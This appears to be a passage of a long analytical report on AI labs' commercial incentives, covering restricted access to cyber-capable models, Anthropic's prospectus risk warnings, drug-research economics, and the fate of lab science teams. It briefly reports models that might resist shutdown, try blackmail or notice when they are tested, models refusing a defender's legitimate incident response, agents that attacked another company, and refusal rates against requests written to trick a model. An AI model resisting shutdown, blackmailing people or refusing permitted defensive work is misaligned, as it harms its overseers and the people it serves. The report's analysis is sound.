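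Who received access is somewhat better evidence. The launch partners fit both the head-start and the marketing explanations, because the companies with the most widely used software are also among the richest customers. In June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) says it chose them because a successful attack on their software could be catastrophic, and that for most of them such an attack could affect more than 100 million people. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026) reports that Anthropic declined to name the new members. A company interested mainly in publicity would have wanted to name well-known members, although the members may have asked for privacy.

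Scarcity made the model more desirable, whether or not Anthropic intended it to. *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (Axios, 2026) reports that organisations spent two months lobbying for access.

Anthropic offered participants up to $100 million in usage credits and set a later price of $25 per million tokens read and $125 per million written, five times what it charged for Opus 4.6. Anthropic earned an average of about $7 in revenue per dollar spent on serving customers, so $100 million of credits would cost it about $14 million in computing. The real cost was higher if Anthropic could have sold the same capacity to someone else, which is likely because it was short of chips. The marketing explanation predicts a free period followed by a high price, but the price could also reflect the expense of running a very large model.

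The head start was short, at least against one rival. In later tests by the AI Security Institute, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 also completed the 32-step attack in 3 of 10 attempts, while a newer version of Mythos Preview completed it in 6. Anthropic had predicted in June that many other companies would have comparable models within 6 to 12 months. On balance, the head-start explanation fits Anthropic's behaviour best, because it accounts for the selection of members and the gradual widening of access. The marketing benefit was also large, and Anthropic's managers almost certainly noticed it.

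### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI grades the dangers of its models under an internal policy, the Preparedness Framework, in which Critical is the highest level. In August it warned that Astra might have reached that level for computer security and paused work on the model, according to ITPro's *OpenAI has paused work on its Astra AI model*. It confirmed the rating on 1 September and began releasing the model two days later. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says that, with the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

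OpenAI issued its August warning before it knew when it could release Astra, although the timing, two days before the launch, makes the warning look like advertising. The rating also obliged the company to add safeguards under a policy it had adopted before it built the model. *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model’s advanced cyber features* (Forlini, 2026) quotes a spokesperson as saying that the release had slipped by "a certain number of weeks". Delaying a flagship model by weeks is expensive. But the delay is weaker evidence that OpenAI acted on principle than it would have been in the spring, because the company's agents had attacked another company, Hugging Face, in July, and a launch without new safeguards would have been hard to defend.

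Most of the evidence in the September announcement came from OpenAI's own tests, including the perfect ExploitBench score that it also put at the top of Astra's launch page. OpenAI also describes assessments led by experts it does not identify, but cites no outside body that had confirmed the rating. Anthropic's claims about Mythos Preview had stronger outside support.

Ordinary customers could not buy the ability that OpenAI was describing, because the general version of Astra refuses advanced cyber requests. Full access went first to a small group of testers, including the US government, and OpenAI said it would extend access through Daybreak Blue, its programme for vetted defenders. The hacking scores in the announcement come from the version with Daybreak Blue access, so security teams could see what they might get by applying, while most readers saw results they could not get themselves.

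OpenAI tested the refusals with requests written to trick the model into helping with an attack. Astra refused 91.5% of them, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. It complied with the other 8.5%, although OpenAI also monitors accounts and uses separate software to catch misuse. Refusals also hinder defenders. Hugging Face says it tried to use Anthropic's models to deal with the July attack, but they refused, so it turned to a Chinese model that anyone can download.

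According to Forlini, OpenAI considers sales of defensive security very important to its income, and they are a priority for Dali Rajic, who recently took charge of revenue. OpenAI therefore has the motive Altman attributed to Anthropic five months earlier, when he also said OpenAI would lean towards broader releases. By June OpenAI was already vetting security researchers before giving them its more capable models, according to Axios. OpenAI adopted Anthropic's approach either because of the danger or because of the sales, and both motives would lead to much the same policy. The marketing explanation fits Astra a little better than Mythos Preview, mainly because of the close timing and the reliance on OpenAI's own tests.

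### Defenders who can't pay much

Cyber defence is a beneficial application that also sells. Banks and software companies will pay a great deal to find their flaws before attackers do, and when they fix shared software, everyone who uses it is safer. The commercial motive least helps organisations with old systems, small budgets and no full-time security staff.

Volunteer-run software has benefited fairly well from the labs' programmes. Many paying customers depend on it, so helping its maintainers also protects those customers. Anthropic gave $4 million to open-source security organisations in April and in August created a fund with $35 million in credits, described in its *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026). The fund is starting with a few larger grants to organisations that help maintainers, so individual volunteers may benefit only indirectly.

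Most of this help consists of credits. Anthropic's credits across the two efforts come to as much as $135 million, compared with $4 million in cash, and some of the first $100 million in credits went to companies that could easily have paid. Yet Anthropic says the bottleneck has moved from finding flaws to verifying, disclosing and repairing them. Its partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by June. A volunteer who receives fifty accurate reports still has to read them and check every proposed repair in their spare time, which credits don't pay for. Anthropic is trying to reduce this work by having its models write repairs as well.

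Small hospitals are less likely to get access to the model. Anthropic's June expansion included healthcare, but an organisation whose failure would affect 100 million people is more likely to be a supplier of hospital software than a rural hospital. Rationing a scarce model this way is sensible because repairing the supplier's program helps every hospital that installs the update. But it doesn't fix a badly configured network or a scanner that the manufacturer no longer supports.

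Such a hospital can now get some of the benefit through ordinary security products. In August Anthropic began working with security companies to build Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, into their tools. Customers receive a list of repairs or an alert and never give the model instructions directly, which makes misuse much harder. OpenAI's partners also keep control of the model and pass on only the results, according to the company's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands*. These arrangements could reach thousands of organisations that would never pass a vetting process, if they can afford the products.

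OpenAI has made the larger offer to organisations with little money. On 3 September it pledged $1 billion in subsidised access, training and technical support, which it wants defenders to use within six months. OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026) gives priority to water and electricity suppliers, state and local governments, small banks, charities and open-source maintainers. The list omits hospitals, although a non-profit hospital could presumably qualify as a charity, and the announcement mentions health systems near the end. A separate training pilot involves a network that includes public hospitals, but the pilot is starting with public bodies and water systems.

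The $1 billion is credit for OpenAI's own products, as Help Net Security's *OpenAI is putting $1 billion behind Daybreak for defenders* points out. At list prices, it equals about 5% of six months of OpenAI's revenue at the third-quarter rate, which is a lot to give away even if the computing costs much less. It could also bring in future customers, as a free trial would. Many of the organisations it is meant to help also need workers who understand the pumps and switches they are protecting, according to Axios' *OpenAI launches plan to protect critical infrastructure from AI cyberattacks* (2026). By the end of the six months, in early March 2027, OpenAI could show how much of the credit small utilities and hospitals had used, which would be much better evidence of access than the size of the pledge.

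### The warnings in Anthropic's prospectus

Anthropic's longest published list of dangers is in its October prospectus for investors, which devotes 93 of its 335 pages to risks. The company warns that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", that models might resist shutdown or try blackmail, and that new models could arrive too quickly for it to evaluate them. A catastrophe might be too large for the whole insurance industry to cover, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*.

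A prospectus has to disclose the important risks, so these pages needn't be a confession or a boast about the power of the product. Under the Securities Act of 1933, people who buy the shares can sue if the prospectus contained a false statement or left out an important fact, and they don't have to prove that the company meant to deceive them.

Suppose an AI accident cut the price of Anthropic's shares from $83 to $50. Buyers of all 980 million shares would lose about $32 billion. If leaving out a warning created a one-in-a-thousand chance that Anthropic would have to repay them, the omission would cost it an expected $32 million. Anthropic sold about 956 million of the shares itself (Anthropic, 2026), so each cent off the price would cost it $9.6 million. The warning would therefore be worth printing unless it lowered the price by more than about three cents. Settlements usually recover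 much less than the full loss, but most warnings repeat what investors already know and barely affect the price.

A candid company and a cynical one with good lawyers would therefore write similar warnings. If a candid company would print them 99% of the time and a cynical one 90% of the time, a reader who started at even odds should be only 52% confident that the company is candid after reading them. Jay Ritter, who studies stock market listings at the University of Florida, told CBS News that companies commonly disclose a wide range of risks when they go public.

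The website The State of AI reads the legal position differently, arguing that warnings about extinction used to be low-risk branding for Anthropic but mean more in a prospectus because the company can now be liable for what it says. But investors sue over dangers that a company hid or played down, and hardly ever over dangers it exaggerated, so liability adds much more credibility to a company's reassurances than to its warnings.

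The law only partly explains these warnings. Shareholders could not sue after human extinction, so fear of lawsuits better explains warnings about smaller accidents that could lead to bans or lost customers. SpaceX, which also develops AI, described its risks in only 38 pages, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*, an Associated Press story. Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk* notes that few if any earlier companies had suggested that their product could end humanity. Anthropic's earlier public statements probably account for part of the difference. Dario Amodei had warned in September that AI might soon be able to direct a swarm of agents that could take over the internet. If the prospectus had omitted such dangers, disappointed shareholders could have cited his warning in a lawsuit.

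David Hsu, who studies technology companies at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School, was more concerned with the content of the warnings. He told CBS News that Anthropic is asking investors to fund a race to more autonomous AI while admitting that "capability could outpace safety", which he called a governance issue with possible consequences for society. His point is compatible with Ritter's, since long risk sections are routine but this one also describes a danger to people other than shareholders.

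The sales pitch is clearer elsewhere in the prospectus, where Anthropic tells investors that building safe and reliable AI is a shared responsibility and that "the market will reward it", according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic lists ‘existential risks to humanity’ as one of its risk factors*. The warnings evidently didn't deter enough buyers to matter, since the shares sold above the range Anthropic first proposed. Trevor Noren of Sage Road Research thought investors should worry about a more immediate risk than extinction, that misbehaving models would stop the company from growing, according to Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic warns of AI’s ‘existential risk’ to humans in its IPO filing*.

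Specific admissions are more informative than general warnings, because a lawyer could easily have made them vaguer. In the draft that Reuters saw in September, Anthropic conceded that models may notice when it is testing them, which creates "a significant limitation on our ability to assess model safety". Anthropic also called safety work "resource-intensive" in the draft but did not quantify this. Elsewhere that month, it had reported that about 6% of the computing power it used for AI research during a sample week in July went to safety.

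## Why markets may neglect beneficial applications, and why they may not

If Anthropic found a reliable way to stop AI agents from exceeding their instructions, people who have never paid Anthropic would be safer, and rival labs could copy the method. Anthropic would bear the whole cost of the research but earn only part of its value. Many beneficial applications have this problem, which is economists' standard explanation for why companies invest too little in them.

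### Private and social return

A project's private return is what its developer gains from it, and its social return is what everyone gains, including the developer. Appropriability is the share of an application's social value that the developer can capture as revenue. It is low by definition for a beneficial application.

Suppose a lab can afford only one of two projects that cost the same. An invoicing tool would be worth $60 million to society, and the lab could collect $40 million of that. A malaria tool would be worth $500 million, but the lab could collect only $10 million. A lab that chooses projects by revenue will build the invoicing tool, even if everyone who works there would rather fight malaria.

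Developers may be unable to collect much of the value they create, for several reasons. Some users are too poor to pay much. If the malaria tool spared ten million people an illness and each could pay $1, the lab would collect $10 million at most, however much better off they were. Some of the benefit also goes to people who buy nothing. A hospital that repairs its network also protects the clinics connected to it, but it will usually pay only for its own protection. Knowledge is easy to copy, so a company that proves a cheap old drug works against a new disease has paid for a discovery that every other manufacturer can use. Finally, some payoffs come only after the developer's patents have expired or its lenders have lost patience.

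The private return can also be larger than the social return. When a lab wins a customer from a competitor with a slightly better coding model, it gains everything that customer pays, while the customer gains only the improvement over the competitor's model. The rest of the lab's gain is revenue the competitor loses. Products that harm third parties, such as deepfake tools, can earn more than they are worth to society.

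### A shortage without any displacement

In the earlier allocation example, the science tool's compute fell from 4 units to 2.4 when coding's *a*, the measure of how strongly revenue responds to compute, rose from 10 to 14. If the lab then doubles its compute from 140 units to 280, the tool gets

280 × 2² / (14² + 6² + 2²) ≈ 4.7

That is more than its original 4, so only the tool's share has fallen.

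Now suppose that the tool's *a* would be 8 if it counted the benefit to everyone, and that the lab captures only 2 of this. The lab captures the full value of coding and chat. The best amount for society is then

280 × 8² / (14² + 6² + 8²) ≈ 61

The tool gets less than a twelfth of that, but it still has more compute than it had before coding took off. A beneficial application can therefore be badly underfunded even if commercial success has only ever helped it. If a lab's science budget grew, science was not crowded out in absolute terms, but the budget may still be far too small.

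The loss to society is smaller than these figures suggest. Moving to the best split would raise the combined value of the three products from about 270 to 288, or less than 7%. Science would gain about 45, but coding and chat would lose about 27 between them.

### New drugs follow spending

Nobody has measured these gaps for AI labs. Economists have spent much longer studying the drug industry, where companies also choose among research projects with very different markets.

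A successful drug creates its own market, so comparing sales with research would prove little. Acemoglu and Linn (2004), in *Market Size in Innovation*, avoided this problem by using the American baby boom. As the baby boomers aged, the market for drugs that young people take shrank and the market for drugs that middle-aged people take grew, regardless of what drug research was under way. Acemoglu and Linn sorted prescription drugs into 33 categories and used household surveys to estimate how much each age group spent on each category. They held those spending patterns fixed and let only the incomes of the age groups change over time to calculate a potential market size for each category, which they compared with US drug approvals between 1970 and 2000.

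When a drug category's potential market grew by 1%, approvals of new non-generic drugs rose by about 4%, and approvals of drugs with an entirely new active ingredient rose by 4–6%. Actual sales also grew by about 4%, so these large increases were roughly in proportion to what people spent. The result held when Acemoglu and Linn accounted for advances in biotechnology and other changes in the science.

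Later work found a weaker response. Dubois, De Mouzon and colleagues estimate in *Market Size and Pharmaceutical Innovation* that a 1% larger market brings about 0.25% more new drugs. On this estimate, doubling a market would add about 19% to the number of new drugs, whereas the earlier estimate implies that the number would roughly double. Both studies find that larger markets bring more new drugs, but the size of the effect is quite uncertain.

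This uncertainty affects the allocation example, whose square root makes product improvements proportional to *a*, as the 2004 estimate suggests. A tool whose developer captures a quarter of its value then gets one-sixteenth of the compute it should have, relative to products whose value the developer captures in full. If returns diminished steeply enough to match the estimate of Dubois and colleagues, the tool would get between a sixth and a fifth of that compute.

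The theory in the 2004 paper also has a feature that the square-root formula lacks, which is that a small market may attract no research at all. Write π for the yearly profit from owning the best drug for a disease, r for the interest rate and δ for the number of new drugs per year that each dollar of research spending produces. Total research spending on the disease is then

z = π − r/δ, or zero if that is negative

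If $1 billion of research a year produces a new drug every two years on average and the interest rate is 5%, the threshold r/δ is $100 million a year. A drug that would earn $300 million a year attracts $200 million of research a year, and one that would earn $80 million attracts none. A drug for a disease of poor people can earn less than the threshold however many people the disease kills. Acemoglu and Linn cite the economist Michael Kremer, who argues that malaria gets too little research for this reason.

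The study's data do not show that the market made bad choices. An older population needs more heart drugs and can buy more of them, so research that follows spending may also follow need. Spending and need diverge when one group has much more money than another, and the study did not test that case directly.

### Research that takes too long to pay

Cancer research is a better test of whether companies neglect valuable work, because some treatments take much longer to test than others. *Do Firms Underinvest in Long-Term Research?* (Budish, Roin and Williams, 2015) compares two prostate cancer trials. A trial in patients whose cancer had spread took 3 years, because many of them died soon and any gain in survival showed up quickly. A trial in patients with early-stage cancer took 18 years. A private company funded the short trial, and the US National Cancer Institute funded the long one.

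A US patent lasts 20 years, and drug companies usually apply for it before trials begin. A 3-year trial therefore leaves about 17 years of protected sales, and an 18-year trial leaves about 2. If an investor discounts future profits at 10% a year, the protected sales after the short trial are worth about 20 times as much as those after the long one. Society keeps benefiting after the patent ends, and if it discounts at 5%, an equally useful drug is worth only about twice as much to society after the shorter trial. The company therefore has a much stronger preference for the quicker project than society does.

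Budish and colleagues tested whether this shapes research by matching a registry of cancer trials from 1973 to 2011 with patients' survival records. Nearly 12,000 trials were open to patients whose cancer had spread, about 10% of whom live for five years, and just over 6,000 were open to patients with localised cancer, about 70% of whom live that long. Only 523 trials aimed to prevent cancer. Across about 200 combinations of cancer type and stage, a 10-percentage-point higher five-year survival rate was associated with 8.7% fewer trials.

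Early cancers might be scientifically harder to treat, or patients might want new drugs for them less urgently, and either could also explain this pattern. Blood cancers help to rule out these explanations. Regulators often accept blood cell counts as a surrogate endpoint, an early sign that a leukaemia drug works, so a company need not wait to see how long patients live. Among blood cancers, the groups with better survival did not have fewer trials. Among the deadliest cancers, where a surrogate endpoint saves little time, blood cancers and other cancers had similar numbers of trials, which makes it less likely that blood cancers are simply easier to study.

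Any sensible funder should prefer shorter trials, so Budish and colleagues also compared companies with public bodies. A survival rate 10 percentage points higher was associated with about 9% fewer publicly funded trials and about 13% fewer privately funded ones. Essentially all of the roughly 120 trials that lasted more than 20 years and had a known sponsor were publicly sponsored. All six approved drugs for preventing cancer relied on a surrogate endpoint or on publicly funded trials.

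From the blood cancer comparison, they estimate that each extra year of delay reduces research investment by 7–23%, and that US patients diagnosed in 2003 lost about 890,000 years of life because of such delays, worth $89 billion at $100,000 a year. That total is much less certain than the pattern behind it, because it assumes that research on other cancers would have responded as blood cancer research did and produced similar benefits. The registry also didn't list a sponsor for about half of the trials, and the study couldn't separate the effect of patents from that of impatient managers. Even so, two quite different comparisons support the same conclusion, and this is the best evidence here that companies pass over worthwhile research.

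### How far the comparison with AI holds

Some of these lessons apply less to AI labs than to drug companies, and others apply more. A drug usually treats one condition or a few. Research on one disease sometimes produces a treatment for another. Viagra, for example, came from work on high blood pressure and angina. Acemoglu and Linn report that their theory still holds if this happens often. But with a general AI model, such transfers are routine. Training that a lab funds to serve coding customers may also make the same model better at biology, so the number of projects aimed at a disease is a poor guide to how much help researchers studying that disease get.

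The lab also gets paid sooner than the drug company. A drug company that uses Claude during an 18-year trial pays Anthropic every month, whether or not the drug works. The long trial still affects the lab indirectly, because a company that expects only two years of protected sales has less to spend on software.

Copying is probably a bigger problem in AI than in drug development. A patent can protect a drug for years after launch, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 soon completed the same simulated network attack that had distinguished Claude Mythos Preview from other models. If a lab's lead lasts only months, it has a stronger reason to choose uses that make money immediately.

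Drug markets also depend less on what patients themselves can afford. The spending in the 2004 study includes payments by insurers and government programmes, which help sick people who could not pay the full price. Few comparable schemes pay for AI tutoring or research on neglected diseases, so AI spending may follow need less closely than drug spending.

The drug studies are therefore good evidence that companies direct research towards paying customers and quick results, but they don't show how much compute a lab should move from coding to science.

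### Replacing workers or helping them

Markets could also favour the wrong version of a product. The economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo argue that companies put too much effort into AI that takes over people's tasks and too little into AI that creates new tasks for them. Acemoglu contrasts automated grading with software that would help a teacher adapt lessons to each pupil during class. Such lesson software would make teachers more productive and could increase demand for them.

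An employer can profit from replacing a worker even if society loses. Say a worker costs $20 an hour, a machine that does the job equally well costs $19, and the best other job the worker can find pays $12. The employer saves $1 an hour by buying the machine. Society uses $19 of resources to free up labour worth $12 elsewhere, so it is $7 an hour worse off. A tax that falls on wages but not on machines can have a similar effect.

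*The Turing Trap* (Brynjolfsson, 2022) extends the argument beyond employers. Alan Turing proposed testing whether a machine could pass for a human, and researchers have often tried to match human abilities, partly because people show that the tasks can be done. Managers like automation because they can swap a machine into one task and measure the saving without reorganising anything else. Workers whom employers no longer need lose economic and political bargaining power, and may then be unable to insist on a share of the wealth that machines create.

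Brynjolfsson also thinks imitation is the less valuable goal. If ancient Greek engineers had automated every job of their time, the Greeks would have had unlimited clay pots and horse-drawn carts but no modern medicine. Most of the value since then has come from new goods and services. He therefore wants benchmarks that reward machines and people for doing together what neither could do before.

Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2023) argue in reply, in *The Turing Transformation*, that automating one person's task can make another person more capable. In their model, every job has two tasks, and output equals the smaller of the two results. Only skilled workers can do the first task well, but anyone can do the second. At first, firms hire only skilled workers, who do both tasks. If AI takes over the first task, firms can hire less skilled workers to do the second.

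In an invented case that satisfies their conditions, one worker in three has the skill and earns up to 1, while the other two earn 0.4 each outside the industry. After automation, all three work in the industry and earn 0.72 each once their employer has paid for the AI. The skilled worker may lose more than a quarter of their pay, but the other two gain 80%, and total pay rises from at most 1.8 to 2.16. If every worker already had the skill, nobody would gain and each worker's pay could drop from 1 to 0.72. Acemoglu assumed such a workforce, which is largely why the two sides reach different conclusions.

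Agrawal and colleagues give taxis as an example. London taxi drivers used to take three or four years to memorise the city's streets, and now anyone with a phone can find the best route. The United States had about 200,000 professional taxi and limousine drivers in 2018, and by 2023 more than ten times as many people drove for Uber alone. But these counts don't measure drivers' hours or earnings, and Agrawal and colleagues accept that taxi drivers' wages fell.

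Coding agents fit both accounts. A software company can use one in place of a junior programmer, and a biologist who can't program can use the same agent to analyse her data. The optimistic reply depends on some valuable task being left for people to do, which was easier to assume in 2023, when coding agents needed more supervision. The argument about replacement is therefore a fair reason to doubt that coding revenue measures social value, but a weaker reason to think that labs should have trained their models on something other than code, since the harm depends mostly on how employers use the models.

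### Why the market may do well enough

The shortage of science compute in the example depends on the assumption that the lab captures the full value of coding and chat. In reality, customers keep much of that value. Most ChatGPT users pay nothing, and companies presumably gain more from coding agents than they spend on them.

If the lab captured a quarter of the value of each of the three products, the social values of *a* would be 56, 24 and 8. Each is four times the value to the lab, so the best split would be the one the lab chooses, with 4.7 units for science. Low appropriability distorts the choice between products only if it differs between them. If the lab captured half the value of coding and chat and a quarter of the value of science, the best amount for science would be about 18 units instead of 61.

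Competition could raise the figure again. If half of coding's *a* came from winning customers that another lab would have served almost as well, its social value would be 7, and the best amount for science would be 120 units. No published figures show which correction is larger, so 61 isn't necessarily typical.

Revenue also determines how much compute there is to divide. A charity that split its compute perfectly according to social value, with *a* values of 14, 6 and 8, would give science about 22% of the total. To match the commercial lab's 4.7 units for science, it would need 22 units in total, about one-thirteenth of the lab's 280. With less than that, it would do less for science than the lab does, even though the lab neglects science by every standard in the example. No charity or ministry has offered sums close to what investors have given the labs.

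The most important argument for the market is that one model serves many purposes. A lab pays to train a model once, largely because business customers want it, and a scientist can then use the same model without paying to train another. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof came from a general model, and building an equally good model only for mathematics would have cost far more than running the general one did.

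### How large the spillover has to be

The example can include this spillover from coding to science. Suppose each unit of compute spent on coding helps science as much as *t* units spent on science directly. The lab again captures the full value of coding and chat and a quarter of the value of science. The lab and a planner who cares about social value each choose the best split of 280 units, taking the spillover into account. The amounts for science in this table include both direct spending and the spillover.

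| Spillover *t* | What science gets from the lab | Best amount for society | Direct science spending in the best split |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.7 | 60.5 | 60.5 |
| 5% | 11.9 | 58.5 | 48.6 |
| 10% | 24.0 | 56.4 | 35.1 |
| 21% | 50.6 | 52.7 | 0 |

At 21%, the market does almost as well as the planner. Coding improves the science tool so much that even the planner spends nothing on science directly. The opposing case would then be essentially right, and critics would be wrong to worry about the missing science budget.

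The lab, however, stops spending directly on science once the spillover, *t*, passes about 2%. By then the science tool is improving through spillover alone, and the lab captures too little of the tool's value to justify spending more on it. When *t* is between about 2% and 21%, science benefits from commercial success but still lacks work that would be worth paying for. Closing a science team could be a mistake in that range and a sensible saving above it, so the closure alone doesn't show which it was.

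Nobody has measured *t* for a real lab, and it surely varies by field. From GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra, scores nearly tripled on a test of scientific workflows but rose only slightly on OpenAI's science and health tests. Test scores are a crude measure, but these are consistent with large spillovers to mathematics and computational science and smaller ones to medicine.

A large *t* would not be enough by itself. The people who need the application must also be able to afford access to the model, which costs money to run even if training it for them does not. While chips are scarce, an hour of chip time spent on biology also displaces an hour of paid work. And the model must be able to substitute for whatever the application lacks, which compute often can't do.

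### What a better general model cannot supply

Laboratory testing is the clearest case of a bottleneck that limits how much AI can help. Agrawal and colleagues model a job's output as the smaller of two results, and the same rule describes drug discovery reasonably well. If a model proposes 1,000 promising molecules, a laboratory that can test only ten will benefit from a model that proposes 10,000 only if the best ten are better. They may well be, but an AI company's extra revenue from coding does not build more laboratories outside that company.

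Regulation adds delays that computation alone can't remove. If designing a drug takes three years and testing it takes 18, instant design shortens the project from 21 years to 18, or by 14%. The human trial still has to follow patients long enough to show whether they live longer. This requirement protects patients, so removing it could do more harm than the delay does.

AI could help more by finding surrogate endpoints, early measurements that reliably predict survival. If the estimate that research investment rises 7–23% for each year cut from a trial holds here, a measurement that shortened trials by five years would raise investment by at least 40%. The American Economic Association's *Are there "missing" cancer drugs?* (2015) reports that Budish and colleagues concluded that research to establish such measurements could be hugely beneficial. But once regulators accept a measurement,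 every drug company can use it, including those that paid nothing towards finding it, so the research is hard to profit from.

Missing data also limits spillovers. A model can't learn from patient records that nobody has collected, or from hospital records that the law rightly keeps private. Mihalcea, Ignat and colleagues (2024), in *Why AI Is WEIRD and Should Not Be This Way*, describe a similar gap in language and culture. Developers gather most training text and images from the web, which leaves out people with little or no internet access, about 37% of the world's population by their figure. Some communities also produce very little written text. Models answered questions about the United States well but struggled with less represented cultures. Attempts to get around their safety rules posed a greater danger in languages with little training data.

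Those findings are from 2024, and newer models may do much better in many languages. Skill in one language also carries over to others to some extent. But a model can't work out a local name for a symptom if none of the text it was given contains the word. Mihalcea and colleagues point out that developers often judge models by standards that suit Western users, so a lab may not notice that a tutoring product works badly in an Indian village.

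The remedy need not be expensive, because even small amounts of more varied data can improve results. Suppose collecting speech and text in a language with a million speakers costs $2 million, and the better model is worth $5 to each speaker. The project would be worth $5 million to them, 2.5 times its cost. But if each could pay only 50 cents, a lab would collect $500,000 and lose $1.5 million. Selling the same model to English-speaking programmers could bring in revenue, but it would not produce the missing recordings.

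## What happened to science and health work at the labs

OpenAI and Google DeepMind both broke up well-known science teams in 2026, as the crowding-out argument would predict. But labs close teams for several reasons, and some closures harm science much less than others. In displacement, the lab moves people or compute to something unrelated that earns more. In absorption, the work continues inside a general model or a larger product. A lab can also spin work out into a separate company, or close a team that has finished what it set out to do.

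### OpenAI for Science and Prism

In autumn 2025 Kevin Weil, until then OpenAI's chief product officer, set up a research group called OpenAI for Science. He planned to hire "world-class" academics and apply GPT-5 to hard problems in physics, biology and chemistry, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI’s Chief Product Officer to Lead Science Discovery Group*.

The group's main product, Prism, came out on 27 January 2026. It was a website where researchers could write papers together in LaTeX, the typesetting language most mathematicians and physicists use. OpenAI had bought an editor called Crixet and added GPT-5.2, which could read a whole draft, rework equations and look for related papers. OpenAI offered Prism free to anyone with a personal ChatGPT account, with no limit on co-authors (*Introducing Prism*, 2026). The company intended to earn money from Prism later by putting stronger AI features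 into paid plans.

On 17 April Weil announced that he was leaving and that OpenAI was splitting his group among other research teams. Mint (2026) reports that Prism's roughly ten staff moved to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and that the company dropped Prism as a separate product. According to Quartz (2026), OpenAI said it wanted to place the science work directly with the groups that build its models, products and infrastructure. The Decoder's *OpenAI loses three executives in one swoop* adds that OpenAI planned to combine Prism, its Atlas browser and other apps in a "super app".

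OpenAI had technical reasons to merge Prism with Codex. According to Neowin (2026), it had already built Codex into Prism in March so that researchers could run code, analyse data and draw figures without leaving their paper. Maintaining one product is also cheaper than maintaining two that overlap. But the merger came a month after Fidji Simo warned staff about "side quests", and The Indian Express lists OpenAI for Science among the side quests the company ended, so whatever its technical merits, a free tool for academics would have been hard to defend that spring.

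Some users lost features they relied on. In a post on OpenAI's forum, *Prism-style LaTeX/scientific writing workflow is painful in Codex CLI*, a researcher complained that Prism's live preview of a paper was moving to the Codex app, which did not run on Linux, the operating system many people in scientific computing use. One complaint doesn't show how many people the change affected, but the damage to science was probably small because researchers could go back to other LaTeX editors.

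The rest of the group is harder to trace because OpenAI has not said how many researchers the group had, which teams they joined or whether they still work on science. The company's biggest mathematical results all came after April, so breaking up the group didn't end OpenAI's scientific research. But those results also brought publicity, and they don't show whether less visible projects in physics or chemistry survived.

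Weil is meanwhile trying to raise at least $150 million for a science start-up, at a valuation of at least $750 million, according to *Former OpenAI chief product officer seeks a valuation* (Sunil, 2026). He has reportedly pitched it as a way to gather scientific data for AI models. If he succeeds, other investors will be paying for data that a better general model can't supply by itself. Work that a lab gives up can therefore continue elsewhere, although a new company will also need customers.

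### GPT-Rosalind

OpenAI announced GPT-Rosalind, a model for biology and drug discovery, on 16 April, the day before it dispersed the science group. The announcement is strong evidence that the company was not abandoning science. The model helps researchers review literature, interpret genetic data and plan experiments. Early customers included the drug companies Amgen and Moderna and the Allen Institute, a non-profit research organisation, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026).

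At first, only approved business customers in the United States could use GPT-Rosalind, and OpenAI did not charge them during the preview (The Decoder, *OpenAI launches GPT-Rosalind, a reasoning model built for life sciences research*). In September, OpenAI opened the model to approved organisations worldwide and set prices that took effect on 5 October. On 30 October, OpenAI published the *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026), a safety document for a newer version.

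Within nine months, OpenAI dropped a free writing tool that any scientist could use and built up a paid model for approved organisations, many of them drug companies. Appropriability would lead us to expect this, since a drug company can pay far more than a university department for a tool that speeds up its work. But OpenAI also has a safety reason to restrict the model, because someone could use a model that is good at biology to make a weapon. OpenAI requires customers to do legitimate research with a clear public benefit and to control who uses the model.

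OpenAI has made part of this work free. All users can install its life-sciences plugins for Codex, one of which connects ordinary models to more than 50 scientific databases and tools. It also runs Rosalind Biodefense, a program for work on pandemics and other biological threats that it introduced in May in *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense*. OpenAI pays the access costs, and early partners included CEPI, which funds vaccine development, and Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is giving away its life sciences AI model*. Academic, non-profit and small commercial teams can apply.

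OpenAI's own test results give some idea of how much a specialised model adds to a general one. The BixBench scores are from the April launch, and the rest are from *Introducing new capabilities to GPT‑Rosalind*, which describes a version built on GPT-5.5.

| Test | Subject | General model | GPT-Rosalind | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BixBench | Analysis of biological data | 73.2% (GPT-5.4) | 75.1% | 1.9 |
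| MedChemBench | Turning molecules into drugs | 25.1% (GPT-5.5) | 27.5% | 2.4 |
| GeneBench | Long analyses in genomics | 20.4% (GPT-5.5) | 21.6% | 1.2 |
| LabWorkBench | Laboratory procedures | 55.8% (GPT-5.5) | 63.2% | 7.4 |

The general model gets at least 88% of the specialised model's score on every test. OpenAI trained it mainly with other customers in mind, but that training has evidently helped biology a great deal, so it made some sense to move scientists into the teams that build the general models.

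GPT-Rosalind still failed more than 70% of the medicinal chemistry test and more than 75% of the genomics test. The small gains could mean that specialised training doesn't help much, or that OpenAI did little of it. The largest gain was on laboratory procedures, perhaps because general training data contains less of the practical knowledge they require.

The launch announcement also compared GPT-Rosalind with human experts. In a test with the gene-therapy company Dyno Therapeutics, the model's best submissions ranked above the 95th percentile of experts at predicting what an RNA sequence would do, and around the 84th at designing sequences. OpenAI took the best of ten submissions, so a typical one would have ranked lower.

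### Free access for academics

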